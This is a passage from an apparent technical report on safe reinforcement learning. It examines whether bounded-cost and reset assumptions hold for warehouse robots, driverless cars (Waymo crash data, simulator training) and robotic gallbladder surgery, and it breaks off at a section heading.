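Infinite means may also be uncommon in practice. If a robot's sensors report only positions inside one building and speeds up to some maximum, there is a limit to how far its inputs can be from familiar ones. With a known K, the reward then has a lower bound, so the first theorem does not apply. But if a small difference between two sensor readings can separate a safe turn from a deadly one, K must be very large, and the bound may be extremely low.

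The second theorem needs no infinite mean. It supposes that every input lies at distance T from the origin, so that a longer run also takes place in less familiar territory. No agent can then guarantee sublinear regret. The proof considers two worlds. In the good one, committing always has a reward of 1. In the bad one, its reward is 1 − K|x|, which at distance T is 1 − KT. Both worlds satisfy the assumptions, and a fair coin decides which one the agent is in. Until the agent first commits, it sees only zeros and can't tell the worlds apart. This leaves two cases:

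- If the agent ever commits, there is a one-half chance that it is in the bad world, where its first commitment alone loses KT − 1. Its average regret is at least (KT − 1)/2.
- If it never commits, there is a one-half chance that it is in the good world, where it misses a reward of 1 on each of T steps. Its average regret is at least T/2.

Over 1,000 steps with K = 1, the agent's regret thus averages at least 499.5 across the two worlds, whatever it does. It must therefore be at least that high in one of them.

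The set-up resembles Heaven or Hell, except that the agent can abstain and a single step does the damage. It is artificial, because a real system's inputs do not move further away when someone plans a longer run. If all inputs stayed at a distance of one million, with K = 1, a single commitment in the bad world would lose just under a million. That would ruin a run of 1,000 steps, but in a run of a billion steps it is a loss of 0.1 per cent, so trying once is clearly worthwhile. Liaw and Plaut prove that, for inputs from any fixed distribution, an agent can achieve sublinear regret by abstaining in very unfamiliar situations.

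### Regret measured from inside the trap

Some guarantees allow for traps by redefining regret to compare the agent with a reference policy that starts from whatever state the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell, where all actions are equally bad, then counts as a success because it always chooses one of the best available.

Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness. It requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best possible from its present position. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Leike and colleagues, whose own algorithm is asymptotically optimal, warn that this property gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps. The agent even has to explore all of them, because they might contain hidden treasure.

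Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem about agents that must become optimal in every environment a computer program could describe. Suppose such an agent has jumped down the lift shaft only a finite number of times, always with a bad result. Some program describes a world that has behaved the same way so far but where the next jump brings the maximum reward forever. If the agent never jumped again, it would stay far from optimal in that world, so it has to jump again. The same holds for any behaviour the agent keeps getting the chance to try.

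If some behaviour destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and this chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. By the theorem, the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The only condition is that the real world does not offer near-maximal rewards forever.

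The theorem does not cover algorithms such as S-OPS, which consider only CMDPs with a known, finite set of states. It also does not cover agents in general environments that give up the guarantee of eventually becoming optimal, because such an agent can decide that further exploration isn't worth it. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action on the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, one more attempt would lower it to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops trying, although the second action might still start earning 1.

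Online learning, which often models the environment as an adversary that chooses the losses, has a similar problem. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that the standard definition of regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary responds to the agent's past actions. Regret measures how much lower the agent's loss would have been with a different action in each round, assuming the adversary's reactions would not have changed. An agent could therefore achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into making every action equally bad.

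They propose policy regret instead, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have been if the agent had played differently from the start and the adversary had reacted to that play. Their first theorem uses an example close to Heaven or Hell. The adversary picks an action that the agent chooses first with some probability p above zero. If the agent chooses it in the first round, every later action has a loss of 1, and otherwise every later action has a loss of 0. The standard regret is zero because all actions within a round are equally good, but the policy regret over T rounds is about p × T. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that, against some adversaries, behaviour with low regret by either measure has high regret by the other.

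Policy regret can be sublinear if the adversary remembers only the agent's last m actions, whereas a trap corresponds to an adversary that remembers all of them. Arora and colleagues let the agent repeat each action for a batch of rounds, so that the effects of earlier actions wear off after the first m rounds of the batch. For a standard bandit algorithm whose regret grows like √T, this gives a policy regret of order (m + 1) × T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the bound is 110,000 for a million rounds and a memory of ten rounds. With a memory of 99 rounds, the bound reaches a million, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

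Plaut and colleagues define regret so that it includes the loss from falling into a trap. The agent and a mentor start from the same state, each follows its own sequence of states, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, although every reward lies between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues then split regret into two parts. Action-based regret compares the agent's actions with what the mentor would have done in the agent's states, and state-based regret measures how much worse those states are than the mentor's. In Heaven or Hell, the action-based part is zero even on the fatal first step, because that step earns the same reward either way, so the entire regret of T − 1 is state-based.

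The regret that CMDP papers use lies between these definitions. It compares each policy with the best one from the start of the same episode, so getting stuck adds to the robot's regret for that episode. The robot is then reset, so being stuck doesn't carry over to the next episode.

### Is every real harm finite?

The strongest defence of bounded costs is that no real accident does infinite damage. A robot has a certain weight and top speed, a warehouse has a certain value, and insurers and courts put finite sums on injuries and deaths. If so, a cost bound exists, and the theorems apply once the operator rescales the costs. Treating a death as infinitely bad would also be unworkable, just like an infinite penalty for overspending, because the operator could no longer prefer a slow robot to a fast one. Resets can be realistic too, because companies replace broken machines and reopen after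 accidents.

For many constraints, the assumption is simply correct. Suppose the operator wants to limit the energy the robot uses, and its motor draws at most 500 watts. A step lasts six seconds, so it uses at most 3,000 joules, which can serve as the unit of cost. Let the threshold be 50 units per episode and let the fallback use 30. By the mixing rule, the robot may run an untested candidate in the first episode with probability

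p = (50 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 2/7

Even if the candidate runs the motor at full power throughout, the expected use is 5/7 × 30 + 2/7 × 100 = 50 units. The motor's physics sets this bound, and the fallback uses well under the limit. An average is also the right thing to limit, because low use in one episode offsets high use in another on the electricity bill, and recharging restores the battery.

Wear on tyres and brakes is similar, as long as the operator replaces the parts before they fail. An advertising program cannot spend more than its account holds, and a passenger's discomfort from jerky driving is limited by how hard the car can brake. In these cases the worst step is only moderately worse than an ordinary one, and its effects pass or can be paid for. The assumption fails when the same quantity is a proxy for a worse harm, such as a crash caused by worn brakes.

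For injuries and deaths, the defence establishes only that a bound exists. The guarantee still holds with a bound of a million, but under the mixing rule the robot would then wait about 380 years on average before trying anything new. The defence also concerns only the size of a single loss. A trap that loses 1 per step satisfies any bound, but its total loss grows for as long as the run lasts.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a related limit of their own model, which is that errors are irreparable only for a fixed horizon. A loss of T on one step is irreparable in a run of T steps, because nothing the agent does later can make up for it. But any given loss no longer matters in a long enough run.

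Under the formal definition, whether a death in the warehouse is reparable can depend on how many robots share what they learn. Suppose the operator rates a death as badly as the loss of a billion parcels, and a new route delivers 20 more parcels per episode than the fallback. One robot needs 50 million episodes, or about 950 years, to make up for a death it causes while learning the route, so the death is irreparable over any realistic lifetime. A fleet of 1,000 robots that share what they learn needs less than a year, so the death is reparable, although the victim is harmed just as much. Liaw and Plaut suggest that models with inescapable traps may represent catastrophes better, because in those models the loss grows with the horizon and no run is long enough to recover it.

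## Does the assumption hold for driving?

A car crash does finite damage, but the worst crash is far more harmful than an ordinary driving error. An agent has to learn from the same cost function that braking too hard may spill a passenger's coffee and that braking too late may kill several people.

### What a driving cost records

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which tests how driving agents cope with unfamiliar traffic, uses two reward functions. The simple one has terms for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The complex one adds terms for comfort, keeping to the lane and the like, so hard braking can count against the agent. The agent learns more from the collision term if the penalty grows with the severity of the crash. In its argument about safety, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) uses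 a model that gives every accident the same penalty.

Real crashes vary greatly in severity. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, publishes crash data on its Safety Impact page. The table compares Waymo's figures through June 2026 with a simple cost function that assigns 1 to every collision.

| Event | Waymo's data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Not a crash | 0 |
| Contact that changes no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph | 41 per cent of reported crashes, leaving out those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 1 |
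| Crash with any injury | 0.67 per million miles | 1 |
| Crash in which an airbag opens | 0.29 per million miles | 1 |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.01 per million miles | 1 |
| Stopped car delays an ambulance | Not a crash | 0 |

Under such a cost function, deaths hardly affect the total. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a lawyer's review of federal crash reports, counts 1,200 crashes involving Waymo cars from June 2025 to July 2026, one of them fatal. Suppose new software prevented 120 minor crashes over a similar period but caused ten more fatal ones. The total cost would fall from 1,200 to 1,090, and the algorithm would treat this as an improvement.

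Weighting crashes by severity corrects the ranking, but a single crash can then make up almost all of the total. If a death counts as much as a million minor crashes, the one fatal crash in those 14 months accounts for 99.9 per cent of the weighted total. Without it, the same driving would have looked more than 800 times safer.

### A penalty as large as the accident is rare

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how this affects learning with the example of an agent that learns to overtake. Its total reward R for one attempt lies between −1 and 1 if there is no accident, and is higher for a smooth and successful manoeuvre. If there is an accident, R is −r.

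If a policy causes an accident with probability p and the penalty for an accident is r, accidents lower its expected reward by pr. Suppose a reckless policy earns 0.1 more per attempt than a cautious one, because it completes more manoeuvres, but crashes once in a million attempts. With r = 1,000, the crashes lower its expected reward by only 0.001, so the agent learns to be reckless. The penalty would have to exceed 100,000 for the cautious policy to score higher. In general, a reckless policy can gain an amount of order 1, so the expected penalty can outweigh the gain only if r is at least of order 1/p. To keep the probability of an accident reliably below p, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require r to be much larger than 1/p.

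A large penalty makes the reward very noisy. The variance of R is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term, and the average of R can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

variance of R ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

With r = 1/p, the first term is 1/p and the second is at most 4, so the variance grows at least like 1/p, and faster if the penalty is larger. With r = 10/p, the variance is about 100/p.

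The table uses the smallest sensible penalty, r = 1/p. For distances, it uses the length of another manoeuvre in the same paper, a double merge that takes about 400 metres.

| Accident probability p | Penalty r | Standard deviation of R | Average distance to the first accident | Distance needed to estimate the average reward to within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 32 | 400 km | 40,000 km |
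| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1,000 | 400,000 km | 40 million km |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | About 32,000 | 400 million km | 40 billion km |

Here, "within 0.1" means with a standard error of 0.1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use p = 10⁻⁹ as their example of an acceptable accident rate. At that rate, there is a 37 per cent chance that a billion attempts include no accident, in which case the agent would have no evidence against the reckless policy. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that seems to raise the average reward, but they have to estimate that direction from the same noisy data. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, a standard way to reduce noise, doesn't solve the problem because the baseline is equally hard to estimate.

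In a CMDP that counts only accidents, with a threshold of 10⁻⁹, the designer doesn't have to choose r. But a Lagrangian method still has to find a multiplier of similar size, and it has only the same rare accidents to learn from.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the agent learns to set goals, such as a speed or which cars to let in. A planner that does not learn then looks for a path that stays on the road and avoids the predicted paths of other vehicles. The planner's safety depends on those predictions. They tried the design on the double merge with proprietary software and data, and describe the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

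### Making rare events count for more

The figures in the table assume that the agent meets accidents only as often as they happen and learns equally from every episode. In *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng propose changing the second condition. They point out that nearly all driving data is uneventful and contributes little to the gradient estimate, while near misses and crashes are rare but informative. If the contributions of uneventful episodes average to zero, the agent can leave those episodes out without biasing the estimate.

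Suppose an uneventful episode contributes +1 or −1 to the estimate at random, while one episode in 10,000 is critical and contributes 10. The true average is then 0.001. An agent that uses all episodes needs about 101 million of them to estimate this average with a standard error of 10 per cent. Counting the uneventful episodes as zero reduces this to about one million.

This removes the noise of ordinary driving, but it doesn't make critical events more common, and the million episodes contain only about 100 of them. In the overtaking example, nearly all the variance comes from the accident, so leaving out the uneventful attempts would hardly reduce it.

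A simulator can go further by staging dangerous events on purpose and correcting for their true frequency, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the car in one episode out of a million, and the car hits the cyclist in one out of 1,000 such cases, so the accident probability is 10⁻⁹ per episode. If the cyclist swerves in every simulated episode, 100,000 episodes produce about 100 accidents, enough to estimate the 1 in 1,000 to within about 10 per cent. Multiplying that estimate by one in a million gives an estimate of the overall accident probability. Without this technique, the simulator would need about 100 billion episodes to produce as many accidents.

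The one-in-a-million figure has to come from observing real cyclists. If they swerve ten times as often, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulation won't reveal the error. The estimate also leaves out dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

### Learning to drive in a simulator

Reinforcement learning for driving takes place mostly in simulators, because it needs far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads. Many recent systems use self-play, in which copies of the agent control the other road users. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic then improves along with the agent and keeps posing harder problems.

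The best-known example is GigaFlow, a 2025 system that learned without examples of human driving. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, it covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training. At that pace, it would cover the table's 400 million kilometres to the average first accident in two and a half days, and the 40 billion in about eight months. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites GigaFlow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, defined as collisions or leaving the road.

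In a simulator, the cost bound holds by construction, because the designer sets the cost of a collision and nothing worse can happen. The program can also reset after a crash, starting a new scene with every car and pedestrian intact. Safety during learning therefore has little value there, since an agent with no fallback policy can crash a million times without hurting anyone. This makes the theorems about zero violation unnecessary in a simulator, where the important question is how the finished policy will behave on the road.

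GigaFlow's result wouldn't settle this even if real roads were exactly like the simulator. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the national death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death per 146 million kilometres. At GigaFlow's rate of one incident every 3 million kilometres, a car would have about 49 incidents over that distance. Whether it would be safer than a human driver depends on how many of those would kill somebody, which the incident rate doesn't show.

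### What carries over to the road

Researchers are still working on several differences between the simulator and real roads. GigaFlow used only synthetic maps, and *SHRED* (2026) notes that GigaFlow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all moved according to the same equations. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving, rewards and goals.

Perception is another gap, because self-play agents usually receive the exact positions of everything around them, which on-board sensors can hardly provide. *Pictura* (2026) points out this problem and addresses it with a simulator that renders a simplified camera view fast enough for large-scale training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains agents on images, but replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation to reduce the data needed.

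*SPACeR* (2025) lists unlikeness to human driving as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, since a policy that only maximises reward may be unpredictable to people. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained agents for 100 billion steps and measured how often they caused collisions, both among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a standard rule-based driver model. More training alone did not close the gap between the two collision rates. However, the paper credits GigaFlow with an effective solution, varying the reward weights during training so that the simulated drivers behave in many different ways.

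Results can also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce GigaFlow's approach using other software, with the long-term aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting agents did not perform as well as GigaFlow's.

A proof about a policy in a simulator covers only that simulator's transition probabilities and costs. Suppose it shows an accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per manoeuvre. If one real manoeuvre in a million involves something the simulator lacks, and the car crashes in one per cent of those cases, these crashes add 10⁻⁸ to the accident probability, ten times the proven figure. For the proof to be useful for real driving, someone has to show that such cases are about as rare as the accidents.

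Some situations of this kind are hard to anticipate. In a rolling roadblock, a police car weaves across all lanes of a freeway to slow the traffic behind it. California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several incidents. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in one incident a car tried to drive past such a roadblock. The regulators also cited the cars' behaviour around closed lanes and construction zones. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and recalled its fleet for a software update.

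### What the mileage shows about deaths

Evidence from real roads avoids the problem of transfer, but it accumulates slowly. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. With no deaths, the 95 per cent upper limit on their death rate, again about 3/n, would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate for 2025. (The rate in the first quarter of 2026 was lower, at 0.99, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). A separate series, in the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, gives 1.12 for January to June.)

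Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, several vehicles collided. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo, according to a preliminary police account. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, but Reyes cautions that there is no final finding on the causes.

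Two of these crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, which gives a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 2.3. The data are therefore compatible with a rate well below the national rate and with one twice the national rate. Leaving out both crashes because Waymo seems blameless would bias the comparison, since the national figure also includes deaths that the drivers involved could not have prevented.

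The comparison is rough in other ways too. The national rate covers every kind of road. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that one of its cars was in. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There is one crash per 200 miles of traffic, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the unadjusted national rate makes a fleet look worse by comparison. Waymo considers its own mileage too small for a statistical comparison of deaths and doesn't report deaths separately.

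The evidence is much stronger for less extreme harm. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. If the benchmark for human drivers is right, the true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 13 per cent of the human rate. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. But there is no comparable doubt that the cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers would.

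A good record on serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it can't show how the worst cases compare. The record also covers more than one policy, because Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions. Splitting them would leave too few miles for each. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If each quarter had its own version, the upper limit on the death rate of a version with no deaths would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. A learning agent that changed its policy after every trip would never collect enough miles on any one policy.

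Suppose an agent learns on the road under the mixing rule. Each trip is ten miles long, and the cost is 1 for a fatal crash and 0 otherwise, so the bound on the cost holds. The regulator sets the threshold at the national average, 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per trip, and the fallback is a driving program with half that rate. An untested candidate may cause a fatal crash on every trip, so the rule lets the fleet use it on only one trip in 18 million. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. At that rate, the whole fleet could try the candidate once every eight months. Showing that the fallback is as safe as assumed would take 545 million miles without a death, twice what Waymo has driven.

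Simulation could speed this up if its results were reliable. If there were proof that the candidate kills somebody on at most one trip in a million, the mixing rule would allow the candidate to drive one trip in 17. But the proof would have to hold for real streets, which would require the missing evidence about what the simulator leaves out.

### Is stopping a safe fallback in traffic?

Staying in the depot satisfies the theorems as a fallback for a taxi, just as staying in the loading bay does for the robot. Once the taxi is on the road, it needs another fallback for situations its software can't interpret. Stopping is the obvious choice, but the record of driverless taxis shows that the consequences of stopping vary.

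In most places, a stop is a minor nuisance. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's car was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes the company had reported in Los Angeles County in 2026, but many cars are hit while waiting normally. In Phoenix, for example, a truck ran into a Waymo at a traffic light, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries. The truck was going more than 80 mph, according to the company's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*.

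Waymo's data by type of crash give a slightly better indication. Its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes (88 instead of 169). Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Sudden or unnecessary stops may partly explain the smaller reduction, although the figures don't show which vehicle hit the other. Waymo still has fewer of these crashes than the human benchmark, so the data don't suggest that its habit of stopping makes it more dangerous overall.

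But crash data miss much of the harm a stopped car can do. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes where nothing touched its car, such as when another driver swerves around it and hits somebody else. It also can't include patients who wait longer for an ambulance. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road-safety agency said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and demanded a solution from the manufacturers. According to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer got the car moved within minutes by speaking to the company through it.

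Stopping can do much more harm when many cars do it at once. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out of action. GSMinfo reports that Waymo's cars were supposed to treat the dark lights as all-way stops, but many stopped and stayed put, as they do when a situation is unclear. A remote operator normally helps such a car continue, but that day there were too many requests. Cars stood still for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a fire crew on its way to the burning substation.

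A CMDP for a single car would miss this effect, because it gives the fallback one fixed expected cost β, which the operator could estimate from thousands of ordinary stops. During the power cut, the harm done by one stopped car depended on how many others had stopped and whether anyone was free to help. An estimate of β from ordinary stops would have been far too low that day, when the fleet relied on the fallback most.

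Sometimes stopping is the dangerous choice because of where the car is. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency services lifted the car. In November 2026, another Waymo was stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, it reversed through a gate, which broke a barrier but may have prevented a collision with a train. A rule of always stopping when in doubt would have kept the car on the tracks.

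Floods show that driving on and stopping can both be wrong. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In November, during heavy rain in San Francisco, its cars stopped in or before the water and blocked intersections. Waymo then paused its service in the city until the roads improved (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026), but a pause does not help a car already standing in the water.

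## Does the assumption hold for surgery?

Surgeons have to cut, so a surgical robot's cost function must distinguish intended damage from errors, which range from losing a few seconds to killing the patient. Gallbladder removal is a useful test case because it is common. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* puts the number at more than 700,000 a year in the United States.

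### Errors in a gallbladder removal

Most surgeons remove the gallbladder laparoscopically, inserting long instruments through small cuts and watching them on a camera. A short side branch, the cystic duct, connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The surgeon identifies the cystic duct and the artery beside it, closes both with clips, cuts between the clips and takes the gallbladder out. The complication surgeons fear most is injuring the bile duct, for example by mistaking the main duct for the cystic duct and cutting it.

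The table gives example weights for five outcomes, with a dropped clip counted as 1. The last column shows the same weights if the designer sets the maximum at 10.

| Error | Consequence | Cost | Cost with a top value of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a clip and picking it up | A short delay | 1 | 1 |
| Tearing the gallbladder and spilling bile | The surgeon has to wash out the abdomen | 10 | 10 |
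| Cutting the artery before clipping it | Bleeding that somebody must stop at once | 1,000 | 10 |
| Dividing the main bile duct | Major repair and possibly lasting illness | 100,000 | 10 |
| An error that kills the patient | Death | 10 million | 10 |

With the low top value, the agent can't distinguish a death from a bile spill. A duct injury that happens once in 500 operations adds only 10/500 = 0.02 to the expected cost. The agent would accept twice as many duct injuries if this prevented more than one dropped clip in every 50 operations.

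A top value of ten million ranks all five outcomes correctly, but rare events then make up most of the expected cost, as with fatal car crashes. If surgeons injure the duct in 0.2 per cent of operations and 3 per cent of these patients die, duct injuries contribute 200 to the expected cost of an operation and the deaths contribute 600. An agent that observes 100 operations has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no duct injury, in which case it would probably estimate a cost far below 800.

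The weights are also hard to agree on. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* notes that surgeons have proposed numerous classifications of duct injuries, many of which mix the injury with its long-term effects.

### Harm that appears after the operation

A robot that chooses five actions a second takes 18,000 steps in a one-hour operation. Every step may have zero cost even if the patient falls ill a week later. According to the case report *Simultaneous early surgical repair of post-cholecystectomy major bile duct injury*, doctors call a duct injury early if they discover it within two weeks and late after that.

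Schmidt, Ezer and Antal (1997), in *Bile Duct Injuries in Connection With 2500 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies*, report 17 duct injuries from a Hungarian hospital. The surgeons overlooked many of them during the operation. Six patients later developed a narrowed duct, and two died of complications. Many of the overlooked injuries occurred without any preceding technical difficulty, so Schmidt and colleagues suspected that electric current had caused them. A cost function that counts only visible cuts or collisions would miss an electrical burn.

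The CMDP can represent delayed harm in principle, because a designer who knew the expected later harm of each action could include it in g(x, a) at the moment of the burn. But the agent has to learn the expected harm from observations, which arrive late and don't show which of the 18,000 steps caused the injury. The observed harm also depends on other people's decisions. *Post Cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in an Acute Setting* reports that most patients reach a specialist centre late, often after several interventions and poor care.

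Waiting for the full result would slow learning. *Bile duct reconstruction following laparoscopic cholecystectomy in England* (El-Dhuwaib, Slavin and colleagues, 2016) identified major duct injuries by looking for patients who needed a reconstruction within a year of the operation. A robot that performs four operations a day on 250 days a year would complete 1,000 operations before the first patient's year was over. If its current policy injured the duct in 5 per cent of patients, about 50 of them would be injured. Many injuries would show up sooner, but the agent could not assign a cost of zero to a patient without symptoms until the year had passed.

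### Resets and differences between patients

Each operation begins with a new patient, so the assumption of resets holds for the robot but not for the patient. If a cut duct causes years of illness, the designer has to include all of those years in the cost of one operation, which raises the cost bound.

Researchers can create artificial resets by leaving out the irreversible step. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained to remove a rabbit's appendix by imitating surgeons. The surgeons gave 533 demonstrations on only two dead rabbits by going through the motions of the cut without dividing any tissue, then making the real cut once at the end. On four live rabbits, they rehearsed with the current switched off and used it only in a final episode. At most four of the 849 live demonstrations in the training data therefore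 contain the real cut, so the robot has the least experience of the step that can't be repeated.

Patients also differ in their anatomy. A CMDP can represent this by making the patient a random part of the starting state, but it assumes that the agent observes the state, and a camera doesn't show everything under the fat. The constraint also averages over patients as well as over the outcomes of a policy. Suppose a policy injures the duct in 0.1 per cent of ordinary patients and in 5 per cent of the 2 per cent with unusual anatomy. The overall rate is 0.098 + 0.1 = 0.198 per cent, which meets a threshold of 0.2 per cent even though the risk for patients with unusual anatomy is 25 times that threshold.

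A separate constraint for the small group would exclude this policy, but it is much harder to test. To be 95 per cent confident that the group's duct injury rate is below 0.2 per cent, a hospital needs about 1,500 operations on these patients without an injury. If only one patient in 50 has the unusual anatomy, it takes about 75,000 patients to find that many.

### Taking over in the middle of an operation

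Over a whole episode, surgery has a better fallback than most domains because a surgeon can operate without the robot. Doctors have also measured how often surgeons injure the bile duct, though their figures vary. The *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* (World Society of Emergency Surgery) give 0.4 to 1.5 per cent for laparoscopic operations. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) cites large studies that found 0.08 to 0.3 per cent. A hospital that takes β from a study with a lower injury rate than its own could choose a threshold that its surgeons exceed.

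Refusing to operate is a weaker fallback because it leaves the disease untreated, and stopping halfway can be worse. A robot can usually hold still or withdraw its instruments without harm before the first cut, but holding still after it has cut an unclipped artery lets the patient bleed.

Surgeons have ways to end a difficult operation early. *Post-cholecystectomy bile duct injuries* describes the "bailout" procedures that the World Society of Emergency Surgery recommends when the anatomy is unclear. The surgeon removes only part of the gallbladder, or inserts a drain and removes the gallbladder later. The paper adds that there is not enough evidence that switching to open surgery prevents duct injuries. The bailouts also require surgical skill, so a robot that can no longer identify the anatomy can't simply carry one out.

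In experiments, the fallback is therefore a person in the room. With one rabbit in the study by Yee and colleagues, a controller stopped an arm because of its joint limits before the learned policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. Equipment can also fail when a person is in control. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a gallbladder operation on a pig in which a veterinarian steered the robot from a console. For 3.7 minutes the console received no data on the robot's state, and the software needed a restart. The danger of such a stall depends on what the instruments are holding when it happens.

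A surgeon who takes over from the robot cannot undo a cut, so the expected cost of switching to the fallback mid-operation depends on what the robot has already done. β describes only an operation that the surgeon performs from the start. If one surgeon supervised several robots, a patient might also have to wait, as Waymo's cars did when its remote operators had too many requests.

### The threshold as a number of injuries

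Suppose the cost is 1 for a major duct injury and 0 otherwise. Surgeons have an expected cost β of 0.002, and the hospital sets the threshold α at 0.003. Nothing is known about a new policy, so it might injure every patient. The mixing rule then gives

p = (0.003 − 0.002) / (1 − 0.002) = 1/998

The robot may use the new policy on about one patient in 1,000. If every hospital in the United States did this, surgeons' robots would use the policy on about 700 patients a year. In the worst case, it would injure all of them, causing about 700 extra duct injuries. *Post Cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in an Acute Setting* gives a death rate of 2 to 4 per cent for these injuries, so 14 to 28 of the patients would die.

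The theorem takes the threshold of 0.003 as an input, but a hospital that chooses it allows up to one extra injury per 1,000 operations, and somebody has to justify that to patients. Setting the threshold at the surgeons' own rate would avoid the extra injuries, but the robot could then never try the new policy, because there would be no safety margin.

One argument for the higher threshold is that it could help later patients. If the robot eventually halved the injury rate from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, it would prevent 700 injuries every year. But most of the patients who benefit would not be the ones who took the risk. The constraint adds up harm over all patients, without accounting for whether each one agreed to take part or had a better option.

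### Constrained learning in simulated operations

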